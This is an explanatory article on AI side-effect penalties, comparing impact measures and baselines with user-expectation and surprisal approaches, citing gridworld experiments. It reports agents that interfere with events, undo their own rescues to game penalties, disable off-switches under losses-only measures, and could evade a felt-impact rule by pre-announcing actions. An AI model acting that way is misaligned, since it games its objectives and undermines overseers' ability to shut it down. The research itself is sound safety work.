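# Surprise avoidance compared with impact measures and side-effect penalties

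## What is an impact penalty, and why does it need a baseline?

An impact penalty is an amount that a designer subtracts from an AI agent's reward when the agent changes the world. It is meant to discourage side effects, which are changes the agent causes that are not part of its task. Another safeguard is to have the agent act as its user would expect, since users seldom expect a robot to do things like break furniture. Because the two approaches overlap, a designer might try to combine them by measuring the agent's impact against the action its user expected. Most existing penalties use a different point of comparison, or baseline, which is a world where the agent does nothing. Whether the user's expectation could replace it depends on what a baseline does in a penalty and what odd behaviour a badly chosen one causes.

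Most of the research takes place in reinforcement learning, where a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. At each time step the agent is in some state, which includes everything about its surroundings and itself. It takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, its reward. The rule by which it picks actions is its policy. Designers write the reward, and anything they leave out doesn't affect it. In the standard example, a robot earns reward for crossing a room as fast as possible, and a vase stands on the shortest path. Going around the vase takes slightly longer, and the designer didn't include a penalty for breaking it, so the policy with the highest reward breaks the vase.

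The designer can add a line about vases, then one about lamps, but can't list everything the agent should leave alone. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, connect this to the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI in which describing an action requires stating both what it changes and everything it leaves unchanged. They split the ideal reward into a part about the task, which designers can usually write, and a part about how to treat the surroundings, which they usually can't. Because people have already arranged most surroundings to suit themselves, a penalty on large changes can roughly substitute for the second part. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who led several of the main papers, described the goal on the podcast AXRP as a minimal form of alignment, in which the agent may not do exactly what people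 want but should at least avoid catastrophe.

### The general form

Lindner and colleagues write the agent's total reward as

R(sₜ) = R_spec(sₜ) − λ · d(sₜ, bₜ)

Here sₜ is the state at time t, and R_spec is the reward the designer specified. The baseline bₜ is the state against which the penalty measures the agent's impact. The deviation measure d turns the difference between the actual state and the baseline into a number, and the scale λ (zero or more) sets how heavily that number counts against the task reward. A designer can choose the baseline, measure and scale separately, and much of the confusion in this field comes from treating them as one choice.

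The scale λ lets an agent do necessary damage. A hard rule against irreversible changes would forbid an agent making an omelette from cracking the eggs, however large the reward for breakfast. A penalty allows it to crack them as long as the penalty is smaller than that reward, but the penalty for walking through a vase must still outweigh the second or two a robot would save by doing so. An agent will still cause side effects if λ is too small, and won't work at all if λ is too large.

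Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) had already made a similar proposal in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. They considered a very powerful AI with a simple goal, such as filtering spam, which it could achieve by shutting down the internet. They gave it the utility U = u − μR, where u is the goal, R is the penalty for impact and μ sets the penalty's scale. They bounded u but not R, so that a large enough penalty would outweigh any gain on the task.

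Their baseline is the world in which nobody ever managed to switch the AI on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagine the start signal passing along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Write X for the case where the signal arrives and ¬X for the case where it doesn't. One of their candidate penalties is

R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

where V is a list of values for millions or billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and the maximum runs over all such lists. An AI could hardly seize much power without shifting the odds on some of them. Comparing odds, where one might have compared two particular histories, also deals with chaos. If an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter who then swings a very close election, the outcome changed, but nobody could have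 predicted the direction beforehand, and Armstrong and Levinstein don't want to count that as high impact.

They acknowledged that the penalty's scale, μ, is hard to set safely. A designer could start with a μ so large that the AI does nothing and lower it until the AI does something useful, but after a million steps in the do-nothing range, the next step might skip the safe range and land in the dangerous one. There may be no safe range at all, because the mere news that the AI had acted could spread and alter economic policy or later AI research. Lindner and colleagues see the same hazard in any procedure that tunes λ by fixed steps.

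### Three baselines

The starting-state baseline is the state of the world when the agent began. It is the easiest baseline to obtain, and it works well when only the agent changes the world. Otherwise, the penalty also counts changes the agent didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands.

The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. Krakovna credits Armstrong and Levinstein with introducing this comparison, though later researchers define it a little differently. They use small simulated worlds in which the agent has a "no-op", an action that does nothing, and their baseline is the state that results from choosing it at every step. This differs slightly from a world without the agent, because a robot standing idle in a corridor can still be in somebody's way.

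*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which is the state that would have resulted if the agent had taken all its earlier actions but done nothing instead of its latest one. The penalty uses a new baseline at every step, so it counts each change only once, when the agent makes it.

Turner and colleagues point out that each baseline rests on a different assumption about what keeps the world in good order. A designer who uses the starting state as the baseline trusts the initial arrangement of things. A designer who uses inaction trusts the processes already running at the start. Stepwise inaction allows for processes that keep adjusting to what the agent does, as people do when they start living with a robot.

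### Relative reachability and attainable utility

Relative reachability is a deviation measure, and like any deviation measure it needs a baseline, such as inaction. Lists often put relative reachability beside inaction as though a designer had to choose between them. The confusion is understandable, because the paper that defines relative reachability, *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), has both a baseline ("stepwise") and the measure in its title.

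A cruder measure, unreachability, is the difficulty of getting from the current state s back to the baseline b. It equals 1 − R(s; b), where R(x; y) is how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. R is γ raised to the number of steps in the best route, where γ is a discount factor such as 0.99, so a state ten steps away scores about 0.90 and a state the agent can never reach scores 0. A single irreversible act raises unreachability to its maximum, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no larger penalty for breaking another ninety-nine. This flaw motivated the finer measure.

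Relative reachability looks at every state in place of one:

d(s; b) = (1/N) · Σₓ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

For each of the N states x, the formula takes the ease of reaching x from the baseline and subtracts the ease of reaching it from the agent's current state. If the agent has not made x harder to reach, the result is set to zero. The penalty is the average of these results over all N states. Breaking a hundred vases cuts off far more states than breaking one, so the penalty is larger. With discounting, an agent that breaks a vase is penalized even if it could glue the vase back together, because every state with an intact vase now takes longer to reach.

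Attainable utility replaces states with goals. Turner and colleagues take a set of auxiliary reward functions, which may have nothing to do with the task, and track how well the agent could do on each if it tried. In the notation used for relative reachability, with M auxiliary rewards and V_r(s) for the most that reward function r could yield from state s, the measure is

d(s; b) = (1/M) · Σ_r |V_r(b) − V_r(s)|

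Relative reachability is close to a special case of attainable utility preservation, with one auxiliary reward function for each state that gives a reward of 1 for reaching it. Turner and colleagues use the stepwise baseline in their own version. For each auxiliary reward, they subtract the value of doing nothing now from the value of the proposed action. They then add up the absolute differences and divide by the total value of doing nothing, so that the penalty doesn't depend on the arbitrary units of the auxiliary rewards.

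The two formulas also differ in which changes they penalize. Relative reachability, as first defined, penalizes only losses in what the agent can do, whereas attainable utility also penalizes gains. Turner and colleagues penalize gains to discourage the agent from disabling its off-switch. If people are about to shut the agent down, doing nothing would leave it unable to achieve anything, so disabling the switch counts purely as a gain, and a measure that counts only losses would not penalize it. Designers can apply either rule to either measure, and the experimenters tried both.

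Neither measure distinguishes changes people mind from changes they don't. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose controller is penalized according to the mass of waste it releases. The controller will favour a reaction that produces a little poison over one that produces more oxygen, and changing λ doesn't fix this. Krakovna said on AXRP that a useful impact measure probably can't be neutral about values, a point she credits to Rohin Shah. A designer could include some of people's preferences in the weights on different states or goals, but someone would have to learn those preferences first.

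### Interference

Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid world to show the effect of a bad baseline. A conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi to a customer, who will eat it at the end of the belt. The agent's task is to reach a certain square, which has nothing to do with the sushi. Once the customer eats the sushi, no state that contains sushi can be reached. If the baseline is the starting state, this counts as a large loss, and the formula penalizes the agent even though it had no part in the meal. The agent can avoid the penalty by knocking the plate off the belt. This is called interference, where the agent stops events it did not cause in order to keep the world close to the baseline. Under the inaction baseline, the customer also eats the sushi in the comparison world, so the agent receives no penalty for it.

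*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) later defined the incentive to interfere exactly. The definition sets the task reward to zero, so that only the impact term remains and the agent should have no reason to depart from the baseline policy (doing nothing, say). If any policy then does better than the baseline, the impact term creates an incentive to interfere.

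They show how easily a scheme fails this test. Suppose the world will pass irreversibly from state A to state B unless the agent holds it in A, and the agent is rewarded for being able to carry out whatever task might come next. From A it can still reach B in one step, but from B it can never reach A, so holding the world in A keeps more options open. The agent does better by holding it there whenever P(A) > (1 − γ) · P(B), where P is the probability that the next task calls for that state and γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99, the agent allows the change only if the next task is at least a hundred times as likely to call for B as for A.

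In their experiments, an agent with this kind of reward and no baseline interfered with the sushi once per episode on average. Adding a baseline, so that the agent gained nothing from tasks that inaction would have ruled out anyway, reduced the average to zero. With a small neural network estimating the values, the average fell from 0.64 to 0.05, and side effects in the other grids did not change.

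Their proof covers only deterministic worlds. Suppose a person comes into the room one time in ten and knocks over a vase. The agent should let the person do so on those occasions and avoid breaking the vase itself on the other nine. To do this, it must compare the outcome with what would have happened on that occasion, not with an average over all the possibilities. Armstrong and Levinstein's method handles the chaotic breakfasts example well, but it compares odds rather than what would have happened on a particular occasion. None of these papers offers a practical way to combine the advantages of both kinds of comparison outside a simulator, where one can replay the same random numbers.

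### Offsetting

The inaction baseline has its own flaw: it can encourage offsetting, where the agent undoes effects of its earlier actions to return to the baseline. For example, an agent might be rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls off the end and breaks. The vase breaks in the inaction baseline, so an agent that rescues it continues to be penalized for the difference. The agent can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

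A toy calculation shows the incentive. Suppose the deviation measure counts changed features, and the only feature is whether the vase is broken. The rescue earns a reward of 1, λ is 0.1, and five steps are left when the vase breaks in the baseline world. An agent that keeps its vase safe differs from the baseline by one feature for five steps, so it scores 1 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. An agent that collects the reward and then puts the vase back so that it breaks at the same time as in the baseline never differs from it, so it scores 1.0.

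Changing the penalty's scale, λ, doesn't save the vase. Keeping it safe scores 1 − 5λ, which for every positive λ is less than the 1 scored by rescuing it and then putting it back. Once λ passes 0.2, a lasting rescue scores worse than no rescue. Changing the baseline does help. If the baseline is the starting state, in which the vase is whole, the two scores swap. With stepwise inaction and a measure that looks ahead to the crash, the agent loses 0.1 once for the rescue and nothing for standing still afterwards, so it scores 0.9. If it put the vase back, it would be penalized another 0.1 and score 0.8.

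### Which combinations failed

Krakovna and colleagues tested these predictions in a 2019 revision of their paper on relative reachability, by pairing each of the three baselines with each of the three deviation measures. Besides the sushi and the vase, they used a grid in which a box blocks the agent's way. On the short route, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes it to the side, where it can still be moved. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, and results were averaged over 20 runs. For each combination, the experimenters chose the best of eight values of the scale, from 0.1 to 300, using a score that measured what the designer wanted and was hidden from the agent. This choice favoured the penalties, since any combination that failed did so at its best setting.

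| Deviation measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | fails box | fails box; fails vase if discounted | fails box |
| Relative reachability, losses only | fails sushi | fails vase if discounted | passes all |
| Relative reachability, losses and gains | fails sushi | fails vase | passes all |
| Attainable utility, losses only | fails sushi | mixed on vase | passes all |
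| Attainable utility, losses and gains | fails sushi | fails vase | passes all |

As the argument predicts, the starting-state baseline leads to interference, the inaction baseline leads to offsetting, and the unreachability measure fails to capture the size of the damage under every baseline. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 out of 1 on the sushi grid and 0.98 on the vase grid, while the failing combinations of baseline and measure scored 0 on both. In those two worlds, the penalty caused the bad behaviour it was supposed to prevent. The penalty was needed only on the box grid, where the agent without one scored 0.

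Unreachability with the starting-state baseline passes the sushi test in the table only by accident. The agent can never restore the starting state, so the penalty is always at its maximum and doesn't affect the agent's choices. The undiscounted, losses-only version of relative reachability passes the vase test with the plain inaction baseline for a better reason. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so it incurs no penalty and the agent has nothing to offset. A separate off-switch test, which Krakovna and colleagues ran without the stepwise baseline, supported the concern about counting only losses. With the inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch under the losses-only versions of relative reachability and attainable utility, but left it alone under the versions that also counted gains.

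These worlds are tiny, and the experimenters supplied a perfect simulator to calculate what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is infeasible in much larger worlds. Within those limits, stepwise inaction seemed to work best when combined with either of the finer measures, and Turner and colleagues' results in their own gridworlds also supported that baseline.

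### Delayed effects, and a change of mind

Stepwise inaction can miss delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, so the present state differs little from the baseline. By the time the vase lands, the drop happened several actions ago, and the stepwise baseline takes all earlier actions as given. The vase would now break even if the agent did nothing, so it is broken in the baseline too, and the agent never receives a penalty for breaking it.

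The usual remedy is the inaction rollout, in which a model of the world runs forward from both the actual state and the baseline state with the agent doing nothing. The deviation measure then compares the two futures. If the agent drops a vase, the vase breaks in only one of them, so the agent receives the penalty at the moment it lets go. Turner and colleagues compare the futures at a single later time, which misses anything that happens after it. To address this, Krakovna and colleagues' 2019 revision uses a weighted sum over all later times.

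Rollouts catch the dropped vase, but Krakovna and colleagues described a remaining problem in 2020. The agent is penalized for a predicted harm only once, when it takes the action that sets the harm in motion, and after that the harm counts as part of the baseline. The agent then gains nothing by preventing the harm, even if it only has to shut a door it opened on its way out. If the baseline is inaction from the start, the agent keeps being penalized until it corrects the problem. People therefore want some offsetting, and a baseline that removes all incentive for it goes too far. Krakovna had concluded from the 2019 experiments that the stepwise baseline was clearly better, but by 2020 she and her co-authors were recommending inaction from the start.

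That brings back the agent that returns the vase to the belt. The 2020 answer is that the reward is at fault. In the toy calculation, if the agent earns 1 for every step on which the vase is whole, instead of a one-time reward for lifting it off the belt, then keeping the vase safe earns 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 over the last five steps and letting it break earns nothing. Krakovna told AXRP that this problem with the reward had made her less keen on the vase test. In the test's first version, the agent could collect repeated rewards by lifting the vase off the belt and putting it back, a loophole she closed with what she called a hack.

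Lindner and colleagues think this relies too heavily on the reward. Many tasks have no finished state to reward. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore side effects in the rewarded states. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after the job is done has a reason to resist being switched off. They want a baseline that lets an agent reverse the incidental effects of its work while keeping the intended results, and they found none in the literature. They add that doing nothing isn't always safe, for example when the agent is driving a car.

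## What does "act as the user would expect" mean when stated exactly?

A passenger in a self-driving car expects it to stay in its lane and stop at red lights, and a baseline built from that expectation would suit a motorway better than a baseline of inaction. But "expect" can mean either predict or require. A parent who expects a teenager home by ten may be making a forecast or setting a rule, and the owner of a clumsy robot may expect it to chip the cups without wanting it to.

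### Predicting and wanting

*Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018), a survey of research on making robots' behaviour understandable, separates expectations from preferences. A preference limits what the agent may do if it is to serve the person's interests. An expectation comes from the person's mental model of the agent, which includes beliefs about its goals, abilities and knowledge. The survey's example is a household robot that doesn't vacuum while elderly residents are asleep. The residents may not want vacuuming at that hour, or they may not think anyone would design a robot to vacuum in the middle of the night. The robot stays quiet either way, so its behaviour doesn't reveal whether it is following a preference or an expectation.

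The distinction between what users predict and what they prefer matters a great deal for a safeguard against side effects, although Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that it might make no difference to the algorithm. Their suggestion is plausible for the vacuuming robot when the residents' predictions and wishes agree. But if the robot has vacuumed at three every morning for a month, the residents now predict that it will do so tonight. A robot that follows their predictions will carry on, even though they would prefer it to stop.

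What people expect and what they want are also hard to separate in experiments. Researchers usually study expectations by showing people plans and asking for labels or ratings. Chakraborti and colleagues warn that people may answer with what they would like instead, and think this could have happened in two of their group's earlier experiments. The exact versions below all use the user's predictions. They include the user's wishes only if the designer adds them separately, for instance through the choice of deviation measure.

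Surprise here means the user's surprise. An agent can also be surprised, when it observes something its own model of the world made improbable, but a robot that throws out the books as planned may surprise its user without being surprised itself. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) describes a simple way to represent what the user expects. For each action, the robot stores the set of actions that a given user would expect next, and it explains itself when its next action falls outside that set. The sets can differ between users, since someone who ordered the robot to clean the kitchen knows why it is heading there, while someone else in the house may not.

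The robot can't observe these beliefs directly, so it has to estimate what the user believes about it. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) calls this a second-order theory of mind.

### Explicability, predictability and legibility

Planning researchers study agents that choose a whole plan, meaning a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. They use three terms for plans that people can make sense of, which Chakraborti and colleagues define roughly as follows:

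- Explicability is how close a plan is to what the observer expects, when the observer knows the goal.
- Predictability is how far the agent's actions so far narrow down the ways it might finish, when the observer knows the goal.
- Legibility is how far the agent's actions narrow down which goal it is pursuing.

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) turns each definition into a score. A plan is less explicable the further it is from the nearest plan the observer expects. Predictability is inversely proportional to the number of ways the observer thinks the plan could still end. Legibility is inversely proportional to a measure of the observer's remaining uncertainty about the robot's goal or some other part of how the robot works.

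Suppose a robot has to cross a grid and can't move backwards. An observer who knows its goal expects it to go straight there, so the straight route is explicable. The robot might prefer a detour because its arm sticks out and could hit a wall, but an observer who doesn't know about the arm will find the detour inexplicable. Once the robot has started on the detour, though, there may be only one way to finish, which makes the rest of the route predictable. If several routes are equally short, they are all explicable, but the observer can't predict which one the robot will take. If the observer doesn't know the goal, the robot can make its route more legible by turning early towards its goal and away from other possible goals.

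"Act as the user would expect" is closest to explicability, because a user who has given the robot a task already knows its goal and may not mind which of several ordinary methods it chooses.

### The expected action as a baseline

One exact version keeps the impact penalty and changes only its baseline. Where the stepwise baseline has the agent do nothing for one step, an expected-action baseline has it do what the user predicts. Let p(a′) be the probability the user gives to action a′, and let V_r(a′) be the most that auxiliary reward r could yield after it. With M auxiliary rewards, the penalty on action a is

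d(a) = (1/M) · Σ_r | Σ_a′ p(a′) · V_r(a′) − V_r(a) |

The inner sum over a′ is the average value of the actions the user thinks possible, weighted by her credence in each. Only the credences come from her. The agent uses its own model of the world to predict what each action would lead to, including consequences she never thought of.

Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, use a formula of much the same shape. Their robot looks for the plan π that minimizes

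cost(π) + α · dist(π, π_H)

where π_H is the plan the human anticipates and α sets the weight of the distance. Since they couldn't observe π_H, they trained a model to predict which subtask, if any, a person would say each action serves. In their experiments, a plan became less explicable as the share of actions with no such label rose.

This is a poor guide to damage, as one of their own examples shows. A robot that has to darken a room could adjust the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs, and breaking the bulbs may take the least effort if the robot can't move about easily. Anyone watching could see what breaking a bulb was for. Chakraborti and colleagues object more generally that an observer may be able to label an action without having expected it.

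An impact measure instead depends on an action's consequences. Suppose a user asks a robot to tidy the books on her floor. She assigns a probability of 0.90 to the robot shelving them, 0.08 to it putting them in a box, 0.01 to it shelving them sorted by colour, and 0.01 to it throwing them away. The deviation measure in this example is undiscounted relative reachability, which counts lost options. There are four end states, one for each action. The robot can reach all four while the books exist, but only the state without them once they are gone.

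The user assigns probability 0.99 to the books still existing, so in the baseline each of the three states with books has an average reachability of 0.99. Shelving, boxing and sorting by colour all give those states a reachability of 1, so none is penalised. Throwing the books away reduces their reachability to 0. Since there are four states in total, the penalty is (3 × 0.99)/4, or about 0.74.

This result is mostly due to the deviation measure. With an inaction baseline, the books would stay on the floor and all four end states would remain reachable, so throwing the books away would score 0.75.

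### When the user is torn between two actions

When the user considers very different actions likely, averaging can lead the formula to penalize expected actions but not a surprising one. Suppose she thinks the robot is equally likely to give a box of old books to a school or to a charity shop. One auxiliary reward is for books at the school, so the first action scores 10 on it and the second scores 0. The average is 5, and each action differs from it by 5, so the formula penalizes the robot for either one. If the robot instead gives half the books to the school and burns the rest, the score is 5 and the penalty is zero.

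Averages caused a similar problem in the example of the visitor who knocks over a vase one time in ten. In that case, a simulator could in principle show what would have happened on that occasion. It can't show which action the user predicted, because she never settled on one prediction.

A designer can avoid the problem by borrowing a feature of the explicability score, which measures distance to the nearest expected plan. The designer collects every action whose probability is above some cut-off into an expected set E, and penalizes the distance to the closest member:

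d(a) = min over a′ in E of (1/M) · Σ_r | V_r(a′) − V_r(a) |

The school and the charity shop now each score 0, while burning half the books scores 5.

The formula chooses one expected action and compares the robot's action with it on every auxiliary reward at once. Suppose there is a second auxiliary reward, for books at the charity shop. If the designer looked for the nearest expected action separately for each reward, a robot that burned the whole box would get a penalty of 0, because it would leave no books at the school, as the charity-shop action does, and no books at the charity shop, as the school action does. The formula gives it a penalty of 5.

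The cut-off is a weakness of this method. With a cut-off of 0.05, the expected set for tidying the books contains shelving and boxing, and throwing them away scores 0.75. Lowering the cut-off to 0.005 adds throwing them away to the set, and its score drops to 0 because its nearest expected action is now itself. The method also ignores differences in probability above the cut-off, so an action the user thought 6% likely is as acceptable a reference point as one she thought 90% likely.

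### A penalty on surprise itself

A designer could instead penalize an action for being improbable. The surprisal penalty on action a is −log p(a), where p(a) is the probability the user gave it. With natural logarithms, an action she was certain of has a penalty of 0, each halving of the probability adds about 0.69, and an action she thought impossible has an infinite penalty. The surprisals of successive actions add up to the surprisal of the whole sequence, provided each probability is conditional on the earlier actions.

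| Action | User's credence | Surprisal | Lost options, against the average expected action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelve the books | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Put them in a box | 0.08 | 2.53 | 0 |
| Shelve them sorted by colour | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0 |
| Throw them away | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.74 |

Sorting the books by colour is odd but harmless, and throwing them away is a loss, but the two actions have the same surprisal. If the penalty's scale, λ, is large enough to stop the robot from throwing the books away to save a minute, it also stops the robot from sorting them by colour for an equal gain. The surprisal penalty is attractive because the designer needs only a model of the user's predictions, not a model of what would have happened otherwise.

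Even those predictions are less definite than the table suggests, because surprisal depends on how finely the designer divides up the actions. Forty books can stand on a shelf in 40! different orders. If the user has no view about the order and spreads her 0.90 probability evenly over all of them, any particular arrangement has a surprisal of about 110, while throwing the books away still has a surprisal of 4.61. The designer has to decide which differences between actions count before the penalty makes sense.

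Developers of language models already use a similar measure, the KL penalty. It is the log of the agent's probability for an action minus the log of a reference policy's probability for the same action, averaged over the actions the agent takes. The second term, including its minus sign, is the action's surprisal under the reference policy rather than under the user's predictions. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) note in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the reference for language models is a purely predictive base model. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) used a policy trained to imitate human players. That policy is closer to a prediction of what a person would do, but it still isn't a user's prediction about the agent.

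A penalty that uses log-probabilities can also encourage surprising actions. *The Mirror Agent Model* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) penalizes an action if an observer who sees it would still assign a low probability to the agent's true policy. By Bayes' rule, this penalty equals the action's surprisal to someone who knows the policy, minus its surprisal to someone who doesn't, plus a constant. The agent therefore favours actions that are likely under its policy but surprising to someone who doesn't know that policy. In the paper's simulation, an agent that was supposed to walk on red cells avoided cells of other colours, since walking on those would have suggested a different policy. The penalty makes the agent more legible, but it may lead the agent to take an action the user would not have predicted.

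### Closeness to the expected plan

An action can look strange in the middle of a plan and sensible by the end, or the other way round. A robot that takes books down from a shelf seems to be undoing its work until it puts them back in order. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati give the example of a car that turns left into a parking space, parks, and then switches on its left indicator. Other drivers expect the turn and the parking, but not the indicator. Measures of explicability can allow for this by judging the whole plan.

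They need a distance between plans, and the simplest is a difference in cost. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, define an explicable plan π as one for which

C_H(π) ≈ C_H(π*_H)

where C_H is a plan's cost in the human's model of the robot, and π*_H is the cheapest plan in that model. The human expects the robot to choose the cheapest plan she can see, and is puzzled by one that looks wasteful. Their main setting is a building after a disaster, where a robot works inside and its commander directs it from outside with an old map. If rubble has blocked a corridor, the robot's best route may look needlessly long to the commander. The robot can choose a route that makes more sense on the old map, if there is one, or tell the commander about the rubble.

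Damage affects this score only if the human's model counts damage against a plan. If the user thinks the robot is designed only to save effort, dropping the books in a nearby bin could be the easiest way to clear the floor, which would make it perfectly explicable.

A common assumption about how people predict behaviour links cost difference to surprisal. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, consider an observer who thinks the agent usually, but not always, picks lower-cost plans. She gives a plan τ a probability proportional to e^(−β·C(τ)), where C is the cost in her model and β is how reliably she thinks the agent favours lower-cost plans. The surprisal of a plan then exceeds that of the lowest-cost plan by exactly β times the difference in cost. In the books example, if β is 1, the user's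 credences imply that boxing has a cost 2.42 units higher than shelving in her model. Sorting by colour and throwing away are both 4.50 units higher than shelving, so cost difference can't distinguish them either.

Surprisal also depends on how many other good plans exist, which cost difference doesn't measure. With β still at 1, a plan that costs 2 more than its only alternative has a probability of 0.12 and a surprisal of 2.13. If there are ten such alternatives, its probability falls to 0.013 and its surprisal rises to 4.32. Sreedharan and colleagues think a score should reflect this, because an observer has more reason to be surprised when the agent passes over many better plans.

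However, each of the ten best plans now has a surprisal of 2.32, more than the costlier plan had when there was only one alternative. The agent would incur a penalty for being hard to predict even though its plan was perfectly explicable. Subtracting the surprisal of the most likely plan fixes this and leaves β times the cost difference.

Their own score for explicability instead treats behaviour as inexplicable to the extent that it raises the observer's probability that she has misunderstood the agent altogether. If she has, any behaviour is as likely as any other. Suppose the user with the books initially gives this possibility a probability of 1%, and her earlier credences are what she believes if she has understood the robot correctly. Seeing the robot shelve the books lowers that probability to about 0.3%, while seeing it either sort them by colour or throw them away raises it to 20%.

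Distances that compare the contents of plans can break the tie. One of the distances in the 2024 book by Sreedharan and colleagues compares the states that two plans pass through, step by step, by the share of facts that hold in one state but not in both. At the end of the tidying, sorting the books by colour differs from ordinary shelving in hardly any facts about where the books are. Throwing the books away and boxing them both differ from it in all of those facts, because either way no book is on the shelf. The distance counts changed facts whether or not the robot could reverse them. If the designer compares the states by relative reachability instead, the result is an expected-action baseline applied to whole plans.

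## Why do surprising actions and high-impact actions so often coincide?

In the example of the books, the one action that did damage was also among the least likely. Most accidents that worry designers are like this, since few people expect a robot to break a vase by walking into it. The link is partly psychological, because people feel an impact when something changes their expectations, and an event they fully expected changes them very little. It also exists because an unexpected disturbance tends to make the surroundings worse.

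### Impact as a change in expectations

Alex Turner, the first author of *Conservative Agency*, asked what makes an event feel like a big deal in *Reframing Impact* (2019), an online essay series he wrote as TurnTrout. His answer, in the essay *Attainable Utility Theory*, is that people feel an impact when they change their beliefs about how well they can get what they want. In his example, a maze player wants only to reach a certain tile. If the tile becomes unreachable, the player suffers a huge setback but feels it only after understanding the maze well enough to see what happened. People can also learn something without feeling an impact, as when a taxi driver who likes all destinations equally hears a customer's address, because the news leaves the driver's prospects unchanged.

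Turner's evidence is mostly introspection. He reported that the intuitions made sense to the 20 or so people who saw the first part of the series, and acknowledged that other minds might differ. One reader objected with the example of a long-gone alien planet whose joys and sufferings exactly cancelled out. Learning that it had blown up wouldn't change what the reader wanted or could do, but it still felt like a big deal. Turner replied that to him it would feel only like learning a fact. Argument seems unlikely to settle this, since each was describing a feeling.

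The theory has an exact form, though. Turner equates felt impact with the temporal-difference error, a quantity that reinforcement learning programs use to correct their predictions:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is how much the user, in situation s, expects to get of what she wants from then on. During the next step she gets r and arrives in a new situation s′, where she expects V(s′). As before, γ is the discount factor. So r + γV(s′) is a better-informed estimate of what V(s) was estimating, and δ is the correction. A situation includes what she knows, so a phone call can change it. V is what the user thinks will happen, given what she and everyone else are likely to do, whereas V_r in Turner's penalty is the most anyone could achieve.

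Her present estimate already averages over all the futures she thinks possible:

V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

E is an average weighted by her own probabilities. Subtracting V(s) from both sides gives E[δ] = 0. If events happen as often as she predicts, the good and bad corrections cancel on average, because if she expected to be disappointed on average tomorrow, she would already have lowered her estimate today. A single event can still cause a large correction.

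### A file that might be deleted

Suppose a user asks an agent to free up space on her disk. One file is worth 100 to her if she still has it afterwards, and she thinks there is a 1% chance that the agent will delete it. With no discounting and nothing else at stake, her expected value beforehand is 0.99 × 100 = 99. She feels a slight relief of +1 if the agent keeps the file, and −99 if the agent deletes it. The average is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−99) = 0.

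| User's probability of deletion | Value beforehand | Felt if kept | Felt if deleted | Surprisal of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | +1 | −99 | 4.61 |
| 50% | 50 | +50 | −50 | 0.69 |
| 99% | 1 | +99 | −1 | 0.01 |

In every row, deletion destroys a file worth 100. If she gave deletion probability p, she feels a loss of 100 × (1 − p). Both this felt loss and the surprisal shrink as p grows, so anyone who judged impact by users' reactions would find that it rises with surprise. Those reactions can be misleading, because in the bottom row she loses the whole file and feels almost nothing.

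It also matters when she learns of the deletion. If the agent announces it beforehand and she believes the announcement, her expectation falls from 99 to 0 and she feels the −99 then. When the agent deletes the file, her expectation stays at 0 and she feels nothing, although the file is just as lost. The corrections over the two steps still add up to −99, but an agent that had to avoid felt impact only at the moment of acting could get round the rule by announcing its actions first.

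Psychologists use the same theory to describe people in learning experiments. *An association between prediction errors and risk-seeking* assumes that participants have a prediction of their coming reward at all times. Before any options appear, the prediction is an average over all the options that might come up. When two high-value options appear on the screen, the prediction should move to 60 points, before the participant has earned anything.

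### How much does surprise add?

People's reports of their feelings support part of this account. For *Decision Affect Theory* (1997), Mellers, Schwartz and colleagues had 67 Berkeley undergraduates play gambles on a computer, each shown as a pie chart with a spinning pointer. Half of the 50 gambles offered a 9% to 94% chance of winning between $5.40 and $56.70, and otherwise nothing. The other half had losses of the same sizes. After each outcome, participants rated their feelings from 50 (extremely elated) to −50 (extremely disappointed). The experimenters told them the money was real, though everyone received $6.

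People rated a win of $56.70 at 36 on average when it was likely and 46 when it was unlikely. For a loss of the same size, the averages were −35 and −45. An unexpected win of $5.40 pleased people more than an expected win of $9.70. In a second experiment, 47 people stood to win or lose $32. Their average rating for losing fell from −31 when the chance of losing was 80% to −40 when it was 20%.

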